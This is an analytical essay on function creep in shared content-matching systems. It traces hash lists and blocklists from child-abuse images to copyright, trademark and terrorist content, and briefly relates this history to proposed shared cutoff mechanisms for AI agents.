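# From child-abuse hash lists to terrorist content: function creep in shared safety systems, and what it predicts for AI agent cutoffs

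## How shared hash lists work and what function creep means

Online services use hash matching to find copies of images and videos that someone has already identified as illegal or prohibited. A program reduces each file to a hash, a short string of numbers that serves as its fingerprint. The service compares the hashes of users' uploads with a hash list, a database of hashes of known prohibited items, and acts when it finds a match. Because the list contains only hashes, many companies can share it without sharing the images and videos themselves. The list-keeper is the body that maintains a shared list and decides what goes on it.

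The method was first widely used against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and lists for other kinds of content followed. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, identified several shared databases for CSAM, one for terrorist content and one for intimate images shared without consent. No shared lists existed at the time for fraudulent advertisements or pictures promoting illegal drugs, but Ofcom considered them feasible in theory.

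The spread of hash lists to new uses is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on other services on behalf of a person or organisation. A shared mechanism for cutting off agents would resemble a hash list because one body would decide and many services would refuse the agent. Its advocates would justify it as a way to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. It is uncertain whether the mechanism would be used only for that purpose, but hash lists offer a long record of how the use of a comparable system changed.

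### Two kinds of hash

If a file changes at all, even by a single pixel, its cryptographic hash changes completely, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But such a hash finds only exact copies, so it misses pictures that have picked up a watermark or changed format. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, points out that such changes are routine for pictures in circulation, and sometimes happen only because a website converts the file.

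A perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes an image or alters it slightly, so it can find near copies as well as exact ones. Ofcom gives a simplified example. The program turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness of each square. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the overall average. The resulting 25 digits are the hash. Resizing the picture barely changes these averages, so the hash stays much the same. But a different picture with the same arrangement of light and dark gets the same digits. Similar photographs of two different hamburgers may therefore match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

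Perceptual matching therefore needs a threshold and a measure of the distance between two hashes. An upload matches if its hash is within the threshold distance of any hash on the list. Each service can adjust the threshold, and a higher one catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

### From classification to action

In the simplest case, an analyst at the list-keeper looks at an image and decides whether it meets the inclusion criteria, the written rules on what may enter the list. If it does, the analyst computes its hash and adds the hash to the list, often with a label describing the content. A participating service downloads or queries the list. When a user uploads a file, the service computes the file's hash with the same function and compares it with those on the list. If it finds a match, it may block the upload, pass the file to a human reviewer or report the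 user to the authorities.

Real arrangements differ from this path in how items are listed and in what happens after a match. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs the shared list for terrorist and violent extremist content. Its member companies contribute hashes with their own labels, and other members can record whether they agree with the label and whether the item meets the criteria. Each member decides what to do about a match, so the same entry can lead to a deletion on one service and no action on another. Apple's 2021 plan to scan photographs bound for its cloud storage, since withdrawn, was more specific about what would follow a match. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, once an account had passed a set number of matches, Apple could decrypt the pictures, review them and, if the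 review confirmed the match, report the user.

Some lists also accept hashes of images that nobody has classified. A person who fears that an intimate picture will circulate may submit only its hash, so that no stranger has to see the picture. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* distinguish a "verified hash", made from an image that someone had determined to be intimate image abuse by the time the hash entered the database, from an unverified one. Under the draft, published in June 2026, a service would review the first match with an unverified hash, according to Digital Watch's *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results*. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* also recommends more review where hashes are unverified or matching is loose. With unverified hashes, human judgement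 therefore happens at the service after a match, rather than before the hash is listed.

### One match in numbers

PDQ is a perceptual hash for images that Facebook, now Meta, released as open-source software in 2019. It reduces an image to a 16-by-16 grid of values that describe the coarse pattern of light and dark, then converts each value to a 1 if it exceeds the grid's median and a 0 if it doesn't. The distance between two of these 256-bit hashes is the number of bits that differ. Unrelated images would be expected to differ in about 128 bits, since each bit is as likely to match as not. Dalins and colleagues report that PDQ's developers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match.

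A sample hash on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software in the programming language Go, begins with e77b. Each character stands for four bits, and b stands for 1011. Suppose the hash of a slightly altered copy of the picture begins with e77f instead. Because f stands for 1111, the two hashes differ by one bit in these four characters. The program compares all 64 characters this way and adds up the differing bits. A total of 26, about a tenth of the hash's 256 bits, still counts as a match, but a total of 83 does not.

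These two totals are typical for a watermarked and a cropped copy. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) altered 250,000 photographs in seven ways and measured how far each copy's hash was from the original's. The table gives their averages for PDQ, converted into bits.

| Compared with the original | Average bits that differ, of 256 | Within 30? |
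|---|---|---|
| Strongly compressed | 2 | yes |
| Enlarged by half | 6 | yes |
| Small thumbnail | 18 | yes |
| Watermark added | 26 | yes |
| 5% cropped from each side | 83 | no |
| Black border added | 101 | no |
| Mirrored | 127 | no |
| Unrelated photograph | 128 | no |

Results vary considerably around the averages, especially for watermarks. Dalins and colleagues ran PDQ on 225,887 images from police investigations and found that 99.96% of copies converted to another format stayed within the threshold. When the copies had a large opaque logo in the corner, just over half fell outside it. PDQ is therefore reliable for ordinary copying but much less reliable against someone trying to avoid detection.

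False matches are harder to estimate. In McKeown and Buchanan's 50 million comparisons of different photographs, the distances clustered around 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the distances followed a normal distribution, a distance of 30 would be about twelve standard deviations below 128 and would almost never occur. Yet the closest pair in the test was only 10 bits apart. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates, so this pair may have been two nearly identical shots. Either way, a service can't derive its error rate from the curve. It has to measure the rate by comparing the pictures people actually upload with the list in use.

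### False alarms at scale

The figures in this example are assumed. A service receives one billion uploads a day. One in a million of them, or 1,000, is a copy of a listed image, and the matching finds 90% of these copies. The chance that a harmless upload falls within the matching threshold of any entry on the list is also one in a million. The service therefore finds 900 real copies and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 47% of its matches are correct, because harmless uploads outnumber listed ones by a million to one.

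In general, with *r* for the share of uploads that are listed images, *d* for the share of these that the matching detects and *f* for the false-alarm rate per harmless upload:

share of matches that are correct = *r·d* / (*r·d* + (1 − *r*)·*f*)

The formula implies that good results with one list are no evidence of good results with the next. Suppose another list-keeper adopts the same software, with the same threshold and error rate, for a target a hundred times rarer. The service now finds 9 real copies a day among the same 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one match in a hundred is correct. Adding entries to a single list has a similar effect, because each entry is another chance for a false match. If the chance of a false match is one in a trillion for each pair of hashes, a list of a million entries produces the rate of one in a million assumed above, and a list of ten million produces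 10,000 false alarms a day.

Published error rates rarely allow such a calculation. In 2023, the European Commission gave a rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash developed to detect CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, the computer scientist who created PhotoDNA with Microsoft, but found no explanation of how he had derived it. The Commission also did not specify the unit. If the rate applies to each upload, a service with a billion uploads a day would have one false alarm every fifty days. If it applies to each pair of hashes and the list holds a million entries, the service would have 20,000 a day.

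The threshold matters at least as much. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) sets PDQ's threshold at about 83 bits, roughly the average distance between an image and its cropped copy, and accepts a 1% false positive rate. At a billion uploads a day, that would produce ten million false matches daily. *PHASER*, a tool for evaluating perceptual hashes, cites earlier forensic work that considered 1% excessive. The usual remedy is to have a person check each match, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also lists as the mitigation for accidental matches. However, a review team that can check a thousand matches a day could hardly check ten million.

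### What an outsider can learn from a list

An outsider who obtained a hash list would see rows of characters like the sample above, and could not tell from a row whether the picture depicts a crime or something harmless. GIFCT says hashes cannot be reverse-engineered into the original material, but that claim is too strong for perceptual hashes. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) shows that they can leak information about the image and concludes that they need almost as much protection as the image itself. This risk gives list-keepers a good reason to keep their lists secret, which makes public scrutiny even harder.

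Anyone with the list and the hash function can check whether a particular picture is on the list by computing its hash and searching for a near match. This doesn't reveal what the other entries are, and in the case of CSAM an outsider may not lawfully possess the pictures needed for the test. Participating companies can learn little more, because they receive hashes and see a picture only when one of their own users uploads a match. Labels help, but their reliability depends on the judgement of whoever attached them. Ofcom lists the need to trust databases that "may be difficult to scrutinise" as one of the technique's limitations.

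The software works the same way whatever the list holds. Ofcom calls perceptual hashing "content agnostic", and search engines use it to find similar pictures. The PDQ comparison above would run through the same steps, with the same threshold, if the listed image were a political leaflet. Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own device before encryption or upload, and Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) argue in *When PETs misbehave* that whoever controls the database could redirect the search to material beyond CSAM and terrorism. Farid (2021), a proponent of perceptual hashing, lists terror-related content, CSAM, non-consensual intimate imagery and dangerous disinformation together in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* as things that should not be so easy to find online. Dangerous disinformation is a far less settled category than CSAM.

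Any limit on what the matching software is used for must therefore come from outside it, through inclusion criteria, contracts, laws and the people who apply them. PhotoDNA's licence set such a limit. Microsoft gave the software away, but largely to organisations that dealt directly with child abuse material. Dalins and colleagues, writing from a police perspective, saw this as an obstacle to wider use and welcomed PDQ as a way around it, because anyone may use PDQ for any purpose.

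### Function creep

Function creep commonly means the spread of a system beyond its original purpose. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications use the term every year, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. His paper *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because each step resembles the last.

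A hash list can grow without function creep. If a list-keeper adds ten thousand newly found abuse images to a CSAM list, the list's proper activity stays the same. If the list-keeper adds ten thousand lawful family photographs because investigators find them useful for tracing offenders, the activity changes from finding illegal images to tracking people, even though both additions look alike in the database.

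In an earlier abstract of the paper, Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation. Creep causes concern partly because those responsible have "insufficiently acknowledged" that the change is transformative and needs discussion. A system therefore expands without creeping when a parliament or governing board announces the new purpose, gives its reasons and lets opponents answer, even if the decision is a bad one. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) condenses Koops's idea to expansion without an explicit decision. That definition is too narrow for shared safety systems, because a board can vote on a change and still present it as a technical update. A more useful test is whether the new purpose received its own justification, equal to the original one. The case for CSAM lists, for instance, does not by itself justify lists of terrorist content, which,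 as Ofcom notes, has no globally recognised definition.

Kornweitz objects to the concept of function creep itself. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay published by the AI Now Institute, he argues that engineers build algorithmic systems for reuse, so creep is the systems' normal mode of operation. He thinks treating it as an exception implies a degree of control by design that nobody has. He is right about the matching software, but its flexibility doesn't determine what a list-keeper is permitted to do with it, and disputes about creep are mostly about permission. His argument is stronger against the proposed remedies. According to Kornweitz, Koops wants operators to assess their systems regularly and explain why any change fits the system's purpose. But very few people outside a hash list's operator are in a position to notice a change.

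### Four things that can widen

"The system has widened" can mean four different things in the case of hash lists, and the later sections keep them apart.

A single list widens when the list-keeper or its contributors add new kinds of items, either under amended criteria or by reading the old ones loosely. Services that already use the list start acting on the new items at the next update, without installing or signing anything. Outsiders will not see the change unless the list-keeper publishes it, as GIFCT has done with revisions of its criteria.

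The use of hash matching expands when someone applies it to a new list with its own criteria. The terrorist-content database in Ofcom's 2022 count is separate from the CSAM databases, and creating it did not change any of their entries. This kind of expansion is comparatively visible because a new list needs someone to maintain it and companies willing to join.

An institution's remit is the set of purposes and targets for which it may use its system. The remit widens when an institution that already keeps a list takes on another task. For example, a child-protection body might start listing another category of image or open its list to a new class of user. It brings the same staff, members and reputation to the new task, which may benefit from trust that people granted for the old one.

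The legal duty to use hash lists widens when a state begins to expect or require a practice that was voluntary. Ofcom's June 2026 draft would recommend that large general search services use hash matching for intimate images. Such a measure can multiply the number of places where a list takes effect without changing any of its entries.

People arguing about hash lists often confuse these four. A critic who cites the terrorist-content database as proof that CSAM lists have crept has shown only that the technique spread. Replying that the criteria for CSAM lists are unchanged addresses only the entries. The four can also compound one another. For example, a company that joined a list voluntarily can leave if the list-keeper loosens the criteria, but a company legally required to use the list cannot.

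## 1996 to 2014: lists built for child abuse images, and their first use for copyright

In August 1996 the Metropolitan Police sent internet providers Britain's first shared list of this kind, which named 132 newsgroups (public message boards), and asked them to stop carrying those groups. The list began with groups whose names openly advertised child abuse material, but it also included groups for adult erotica further down, including one about cheerleaders. Parliament had not debated the request, and a minister warned that the police would act against companies that ignored it.

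Under this pressure, the industry agreed to the creation of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) that September. The IWF is a charity funded largely by internet companies. Its analysts examine images that the public reports, decide whether they break British law and ask British hosts to remove those that do. For pages hosted abroad, the IWF keeps a list of web addresses that internet providers can block. This list typically held 500 to 800 addresses at first, and 5,000 to 12,000 once the IWF began searching for material itself. The IWF later added a hash list, which had passed one million images by the time Farid wrote the essay *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM* for the IWF's 2021 annual report.

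In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has a similar role. Companies and the public send it reports, and its examiners identify the images. It also maintained the first hash list for PhotoDNA.

### Why PhotoDNA looked only for known images

In 2003, technology companies formed a group called the Technology Coalition to build tools against the sexual exploitation of children online. By 2008, according to Farid, they had not found or agreed on any. In an interview for Fairbrother's *Safeguarding Podcast*, he said the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem. They wanted software that could tell whether an unfamiliar picture showed a child, how old the child was and whether the content was sexual. As Fairbrother understood the requirements, the software had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, recognise at least 99% of abuse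 images and raise a false alarm no more than once in 50 billion. Farid agreed that such requirements were bound to fail.

Farid's alternative came from two remarks by Ernie Allen, then head of NCMEC, at a meeting in Washington. Allen said that NCMEC's staff had already identified millions of abuse images by eye, and that the same images kept circulating for years, even decades. Farid therefore proposed the smaller goal of stopping people from sharing copies of pictures that an examiner had already seen. Software built for this would miss every new image, but it would only have to recognise known pictures, without estimating anyone's age or identifying a sexual act.

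Farid writes that besides feasibility, he and Microsoft considered what was best for victims, who suffer from the continued sharing of their abuse, and what companies would find "palatable". He told Fairbrother that the smaller goal achieved more than he had expected. People who trade in these images usually have hundreds or thousands, so a single match can justify a search warrant for the rest.

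The European Commission later gave the required rate of one false alarm in 50 billion as PhotoDNA's error rate. If Fairbrother's recollection is right, the number predates the software and may have started as a design target. Farid uses it in the same interview to describe what PhotoDNA achieves.

The first list was much narrower than British law, which covers indecent images of anyone under 18. All the children in the listed images were under 12, every image showed an explicit sexual act, and human moderators had checked each one three times. The test version held 12 hashes, and the list later grew to about 80,000.

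Even so, companies were slow to adopt the technology. Farid thinks they feared that removing CSAM "opens the gate" to demands that they also deal with terrorism, illegal drugs, weapons and misinformation. He regards this as self-interest, because moderation is a burden on companies that make money from what users upload. He also dismisses the argument that a system for finding CSAM will end up suppressing political dissent, since PhotoDNA had by then been used for over ten years without this happening. But this record is evidence only against the prediction about dissent. The companies were right to expect demands to moderate other harmful content, and Farid himself proposed in 2016 that they use the technique against extremist material.

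Microsoft's licence also kept the software close to its original purpose. Microsoft says in *PhotoDNA* that it donated the technology to NCMEC and provides it free to qualified organisations "for the purpose of combatting child exploitation". Platforms and police forces have to apply for access, so the licensor can reject an applicant who has another purpose in mind. This is a stronger safeguard than a statement of good intentions, but the licensor can also approve a new purpose.

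### Why these images suited automatic matching

Automatic matching is most reliable when the legality of an upload does not depend on who uploads the picture, to whom or why, because a hash list does not record any of these.

Whether an image of young children being abused is legal almost never depends on who has it or where it appears. Nearly every country bans such images, and in the United States, as Farid points out, possession is illegal even for someone who claims to be doing research. An examiner who has classified such a picture once has in effect classified every copy of it, on any service and in almost any country. The classification also remains useful for a long time, because the same pictures reappear for decades.

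Unlike a child abuse image, a film clip can be lawful or infringing depending on who uploads it and why. A studio may upload a clip from its own film, a critic may be entitled to quote it, and a third person may infringe copyright by uploading an identical file. A match proves that the clip is a copy, but someone still has to find out whether the uploader had permission or a legal exception applies.

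Child protection has borderline cases too. Age can be hard to judge in pictures of teenagers, and Farid notes that Britain bans some drawn depictions of abuse that American law treats less strictly. The entries chosen for the first PhotoDNA list avoided most of these problems.

### Cleanfeed and the Newzbin2 order

The clearest early extension involved web addresses rather than hashes. In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched a filter called Cleanfeed to block the pages on the IWF's list. Arnold (2014), in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*, a High Court judgment on website blocking, describes a two-stage check. The filter first checks whether the requested site's IP address hosts any blocked content, and lets the request through if it doesn't. Otherwise, a second stage checks the exact page and stops the request only if that page is on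 the list, so BT can block one page without blocking everything else on the same server. The IWF sends an encrypted list twice a day, and the process needs little human work.

Other providers soon installed similar filters. In 2006 a Home Office minister told all providers to install them by the end of 2007 or face legislation. By mid-2008 the filters covered about 95% of consumer broadband connections, and the government did not legislate. The Home Office also said it had considered requiring providers to block articles that glorified terrorism, but it did not introduce such a rule.

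The film industry was more persistent. Newzbin was a subscription website that helped people download pirated films from Usenet, the network of newsgroups that had worried the police in 1996. It closed after the High Court found it liable for copyright infringement in 2010, but unknown operators abroad then opened a nearly identical site, Newzbin2, at the same address. Six Hollywood studios asked the court to make BT block the new site. They relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which allows the High Court to issue an order against a service provider that knows people are using its service to infringe copyright.

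*NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011) reports that the studios asked for the same system BT already used against child abuse sites. Their draft order, reprinted in SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), named that system, Cleanfeed, and stated that using it would be enough to comply. According to SCL's *Newzbin Block*, the final order of October 2011 applied to customers "to whose internet service the system known as Cleanfeed is applied", so it covered only those whose connections went through the child abuse filter.

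BT raised many objections. It argued that the order would amount to a general duty to monitor its customers, which European law prohibited, and would violate freedom of expression. The judge, again Arnold, disagreed because the order covered one specific site and was a foreseeable use of the statute. BT also warned that many similar requests would follow, but he thought this unlikely because the studios had needed two expensive court actions to get this far. When BT objected that users could get around the block, he replied that it would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of them.

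Cleanfeed weakened BT's position. A digest of the case, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, summarises the court's view that BT "had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems" and could not now deny it. The filter also made the order cheap. BT estimated that the block would cost £5,000 to set up and £100 for each later update. It had already spent a six-figure sum, at least twenty times the set-up estimate, on Cleanfeed for child protection. *Sky blocks Newzbin, important legal and technical questions need answering*, a mailing-list post, quotes the October ruling, in which the judge found that the cost to BT would be "modest and proportionate".

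The studios might have won even without Cleanfeed. The High Court has had the power to order such blocks since 2003, a year before BT launched the filter. Most of the other large providers did not use their child abuse filters to carry out copyright orders, as Arnold's description of their systems in 2014 shows.

| Provider | Filter for child abuse pages | System for copyright orders |
|---|---|---|
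| BT | Cleanfeed | Cleanfeed, later together with a second system |
| Virgin | Web Blocker 2 | Web Blocker 2, after modification |
| TalkTalk | Detica | A system bought for parental controls |
| Sky | Mohawk | Hawkeye, built only for copyright orders |
| EE | A separate system | Procera |

Sky spent a six-figure sum on Hawkeye, so blocking was possible without a shared filter. Cleanfeed mattered mainly in the test case, because it let the studios ask for something BT was already visibly doing. After BT lost, the providers stopped opposing such orders, and judges decided most applications without a hearing.

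### From copyright to trademarks

The orders that Arnold listed in October 2014 covered 41 websites, and applications for another 36 were pending. He did not consider this a flood, and thought that rights-holders had concentrated on the worst offenders, as he had predicted. The case before him would widen the practice again, because Richemont, the owner of Cartier and Montblanc, wanted the five largest providers to block six websites that sold counterfeit goods. As far as the lawyers knew, this was probably the first application of its kind against internet providers in the European Union.

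No equivalent of section 97A existed for trademarks, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions where it is "just and convenient". He noted that the providers already had the technology and had made much of the investment for other reasons, in particular the IWF's list and parental controls, so one more order would cost them relatively little. He rejected Richemont's argument that he should consider only the cost of its own application, because the burden on providers came from all the orders together.

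It troubled him that Richemont had confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites, yet nothing explained why it had picked these six, the most popular of which ranked below five millionth in the world. The cost of getting a court order limited blocking more than the cost of carrying it out. Filtering was cheap enough that Richemont could otherwise have asked for thousands of blocks, but an unopposed copyright application cost the film studios around £14,000 per website. At that price, applications against all 46,000 sites would have cost about £644 million.

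Arnold granted the orders "after some hesitation" and added safeguards. Customers could ask the court to change an order, and the notice on a blocked site had to state this right and name whoever had obtained the order. He also included a sunset clause, provisionally set at two years, after which the orders would lapse unless the providers agreed to extend them or the court did so.

By the test in the previous section, this was expansion without much function creep. The new purpose was justified separately and in public, after argument from both sides, and the judge considered alternatives such as asking hosts to remove the sites. Only part of the cost argument came from child protection. But the court did not review every later entry. Rights-holders could send providers new addresses for a site already under a blocking order, and the providers relied entirely on the rights-holders to send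 the right ones. In August 2013, BT and Virgin acted on a notification from the FA Premier League and blocked an address that also hosted the *Radio Times* website. The mistake took four days to correct.

The UK Supreme Court later changed who paid for blocking. According to the press summary of *Cartier International AG and others (Respondents) v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018), rights-holders must ordinarily cover an innocent provider's reasonable costs of carrying out a blocking order, because they seek it in their own commercial interest. But they do not have to help pay for the filters. Wiggin's *Cartier v BT*, a note by the law firm that had represented Richemont, quotes the court as saying that "most if not all" of the costs of buying and managing the filters would arise anyway, for example to block child abuse images. After the ruling, rights-holders ordinarily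 paid for each new block, while providers still paid for much of the equipment because they needed it for child protection and parental controls.

### Police blocklists in the Nordic countries

Police in Finland could add a site to their blocklist themselves, whereas copyright owners in Britain had to persuade a judge. *ENDitorial* (2008), published by EDRi, a European association of digital-rights groups that opposed such blocking, describes the Finnish law. From January 2007, it allowed the police to keep a secret list of child abuse sites and give it to internet providers. Using the list was officially voluntary, but there were strong hints that it would become compulsory if providers refused.

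In February 2008 the police added lapsiporno.info, a Finnish website whose name means "child porn", to their secret list. The site contained no pornography. Its owner, the activist Matti Nikki, used it to criticise the filter and published parts of the list, including links to blocked sites. The police had a child-protection reason to block it, since someone could use the links to look for abuse images. But the links were also Nikki's evidence that the police were blocking sites arbitrarily, and readers could hardly check his claim without them.

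In May 2009 the Helsinki Administrative Court decided that complaints about the list were not allowed, according to EDRi's *Finland*. Two years later the same court ruled in Nikki's favour because the law was meant for foreign websites and his was Finnish, as EDRi's *Finland* (2011) reports. In 2013, when the site had been on the list for five years, a higher court overturned that ruling and, in EDRi's account, put society's duty to protect children above freedom of speech. Parliament had approved a list of foreign abuse sites, and the courts had now allowed it to include a Finnish site that criticised the list, without any change to the statute.

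Another Finnish case looks more like a simple error. In September 2008, at least two internet providers blocked the website of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. A mailing-list message, *W3C filtered as child porn by Finnish ISP* (Laurio, 2008), quotes a blogger who traced the block to the police list but did not know why the site was on it. Finns had meanwhile proposed extending the list to sites that link to pirated works, and then to online poker.

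In a similar dispute in July 2007, Swedish police considered adding The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, to their child abuse blocklist because of files allegedly available through it. Rick Falkvinge, leader of the Pirate Party, accused them of using the filter to shut down a site they had failed to close the year before. The police then decided against listing it and said its administrators had removed the files. EDRi's *Sweden wants tougher laws against file sharers* also reports the administrators' claim that nobody had told them which files were illegal. The police may have been trying to use the list against piracy, but this is unproven.

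The intention is clearer in Denmark. Johan Schlüter, a lobbyist for copyright owners, told an audience that his side monitored child abuse material online to show politicians that filtering worked. "Child porn is an issue they understand," he said, according to *Music Industry says "Child Pornography is Great"* (2010). By 2010 all major Danish providers were blocking The Pirate Bay. The account comes from an opponent of the copyright lobby, who credits the strategy with that success. The order of events does not prove that politicians or courts needed the example, but the account does show that at least one lobbyist saw child protection as a way to gain acceptance for a tool he wanted for copyright enforcement.

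### Evidence on the other side

Farid told Fairbrother that YouTube introduced Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted material in uploads, before PhotoDNA existed. He put this down to the threat of lawsuits worth billions of dollars, and complained that society had protected the film and music industries before it protected children. He also compared PhotoDNA to the older practice of scanning email attachments for known viruses. Content ID therefore can't count as function creep from child abuse lists, and neither can later copyright systems that descend from it. In Britain, by contrast, copyright owners borrowed a filter and part of an argument from child protection.

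The IWF is a different kind of counterexample because its remit widened and then shrank. It began with child abuse images and later also accepted reports of criminally obscene adult material and incitement to racial hatred. It stopped taking reports of racial hatred in April 2011, after the police had set up their own website for them, and of adult obscenity in 2017. Its address list remained limited to child sexual abuse even after the court-ordered block on Newzbin2. An institution can drop a task, especially when another body takes it over. But dropping these two categories was easier than narrowing a blocklist would have been. The IWF had handled them through reports about material hosted in Britain and had kept them off its address list, so no internet provider had to unblock anything.

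## 2015 to 2018: the method is taken up for terrorist content

In 2008, the year Farid began working with Microsoft on PhotoDNA, US Senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube remove hundreds of Al-Qaeda training videos. YouTube removed eighty under its own rules and left many others online. In December 2016, YouTube, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to share a list of hashes of terrorist images and videos. In *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018), the law professor Danielle Citron attributes this change of course to threats from European governments.

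### Pressure from governments

Police were already getting such material removed informally. Britain's Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit reported items to companies and asked them to take them down. Citron counts 249,091 removals between 2010 and 2015, and British officials said the companies were so cooperative that formal notices were unnecessary. Europol, the EU's police agency, launched a similar unit in July 2015. Within a year it had referred over 3,200 items for removal and companies had taken down 91% of them, according to the European Commission's *Your applications for access to documents* (2016). That percentage measures how often companies agreed with Europol, but not how much of the material was illegal. Ernst, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission for the share that was illegal in a written question, *EU Internet Forum and content removal* (2017).

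Referrals had an obvious weakness. Each dealt with one copy on one service, and anyone could upload the same video elsewhere.

Meanwhile, a series of attacks increased the pressure on companies. After gunmen attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, French President François Hollande called for a law making social media companies criminally liable for their users' extremist content. In November, attackers killed 130 people in Paris. On 3 December the Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, where interior ministers and Europol met the large internet companies to work out what the Commission called a "joint, voluntary approach". The Brussels bombings followed in March 2016. A month later, according to EDRi's *Joint Referral Platform* (2016), the Commission disclosed that the industry was developing a platform of that name. Its goal was to stop people from uploading material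 that one site had removed to another site.

### eGLYPH and the companies' hesitation

In June 2016, Farid and the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit founded by former US officials, presented a tool for the same purpose called eGLYPH. It extended the kind of hashing used in PhotoDNA from still images to video and audio. The project also proposed a National Office for Reporting Extremism, which would keep a comprehensive database of extremist content for all companies to use. The White House welcomed the initiative, and Microsoft was already funding Farid's work.

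The large companies hesitated, but had little objection to the matching itself. Reuters' *Google, Facebook Quietly Move Toward Automatic Blocking of Extremist Videos* (2016) reports that YouTube and Facebook were already using automatic matching against Islamic State videos, with technology first developed to find copyrighted material. The two companies therefore took the method at least partly from copyright enforcement.

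The companies were more worried about who would control a shared list. In late April 2016, Facebook led a call with YouTube, Twitter and others to discuss options including the Counter Extremism Project's system, a new non-profit body under industry control, and an expanded role for an existing one. According to Reuters, all the options involved hashing, and NCMEC, which keeps the PhotoDNA list, was a possible model. Participants were wary of letting an outside group define unacceptable content.

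They also expected governments to take an interest in a central database of terrorist images. "They would all come knocking," said an unnamed industry official quoted by Kavanaugh in *The controversial algorithm that could scrub the internet of ISIS propaganda*. Others feared that a government could use such a database against political opponents while claiming to fight terrorism. Mark Wallace, chief executive of the Counter Extremism Project, did little to calm this fear when he told reporters that governments would probably play a key role in deciding what counted as extremist.

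The companies did not adopt eGLYPH. The Counter Extremism Project later complained, in *Developing Technology to Moderate Content is not a Moneymaking Adventure*, that they still had not done so even though it was free.

### Whether the method suits terrorist content

The case for using the method on terrorist content rested on the observation behind PhotoDNA that the same files keep coming back. Farid told the American radio network PRI that extremist content doesn't change from day to day, which makes it suitable for a database of known items. He wanted to list only the "worst of the worst", such as beheadings and explicit calls to violence, and to leave out anything doubtful.

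Small companies had another reason to want a shared list. They could not afford the staff to review everything their users uploaded, or experts to recognise each armed group's propaganda. A shared list would let them use the work of larger companies.

The main objection was that terrorist content had no agreed definition, and US law doesn't prohibit terrorist messaging as such. The closest thing to a common standard was the United Nations Security Council's list of sanctioned organisations. Microsoft adopted the list in May 2016, when it banned material supporting those organisations from its consumer services (CNNMoney, 2016). The list specifies which groups count, but someone still has to decide whether a particular video supports them.

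Context is also a problem, as it is with film clips. The same execution video can be propaganda when an Islamic State supporter posts it, news when a broadcaster shows it and evidence of a war crime when an investigator keeps a copy. Well before the database existed, Roll Call (2015) described this difficulty and noted that internet freedom advocates regarded much of the material as part of the historical record. Techdirt's *This Will Backfire* added that matching could remove videos made to rebut the propaganda.

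Farid's restriction to the worst material answers the first objection better than the second. Few people would dispute that a beheading video made by the Islamic State is terrorist content, but no one can tell from its brutality why someone has posted it. The restriction was hard to keep to even within his own project. Wallace's examples of what the tool should find included a picture of an Islamic State fighter carrying a flag across the Syrian desert, though a newspaper could print that picture without anyone objecting.

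### The December 2016 announcement

On 5 December 2016, the four companies announced the database in a joint statement, which Google published as *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*. The database would hold hashes of violent terrorist imagery and terrorist recruitment images and videos that a member had already removed from its own service. The companies would begin with "the most extreme and egregious" items, those most likely to violate the rules of all four.

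Under the statement, each company would choose which hashes to contribute. If another company found a match, it would review the item under its own policies and definition of terrorist content, and removal would not be automatic. Each company would also keep its own appeal process. According to RFE/RL's *Social-Media Giants Team Up To Curb Terrorist Content* (2016), Facebook would host the database.

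The result resembled the child abuse lists less than the Counter Extremism Project's proposal did.

| | NCMEC's list for PhotoDNA | Counter Extremism Project's proposal | The companies' database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the entries | NCMEC | The project, with companies, governments and other organisations | Each company, from its own removals |
| What may enter | Child sexual abuse images | Extremist content | "Most extreme and egregious" terrorist images and videos |
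| Who keeps the list | NCMEC | A new national office | Facebook, as host |

The companies copied the technique and the idea of a shared list, but they did not set up an equivalent of the specialist body that classifies images for everyone. They also added nothing to the child abuse lists. Citron, a critic of the new database, acknowledges that NCMEC's list "has not morphed" into a tool for censoring other material.

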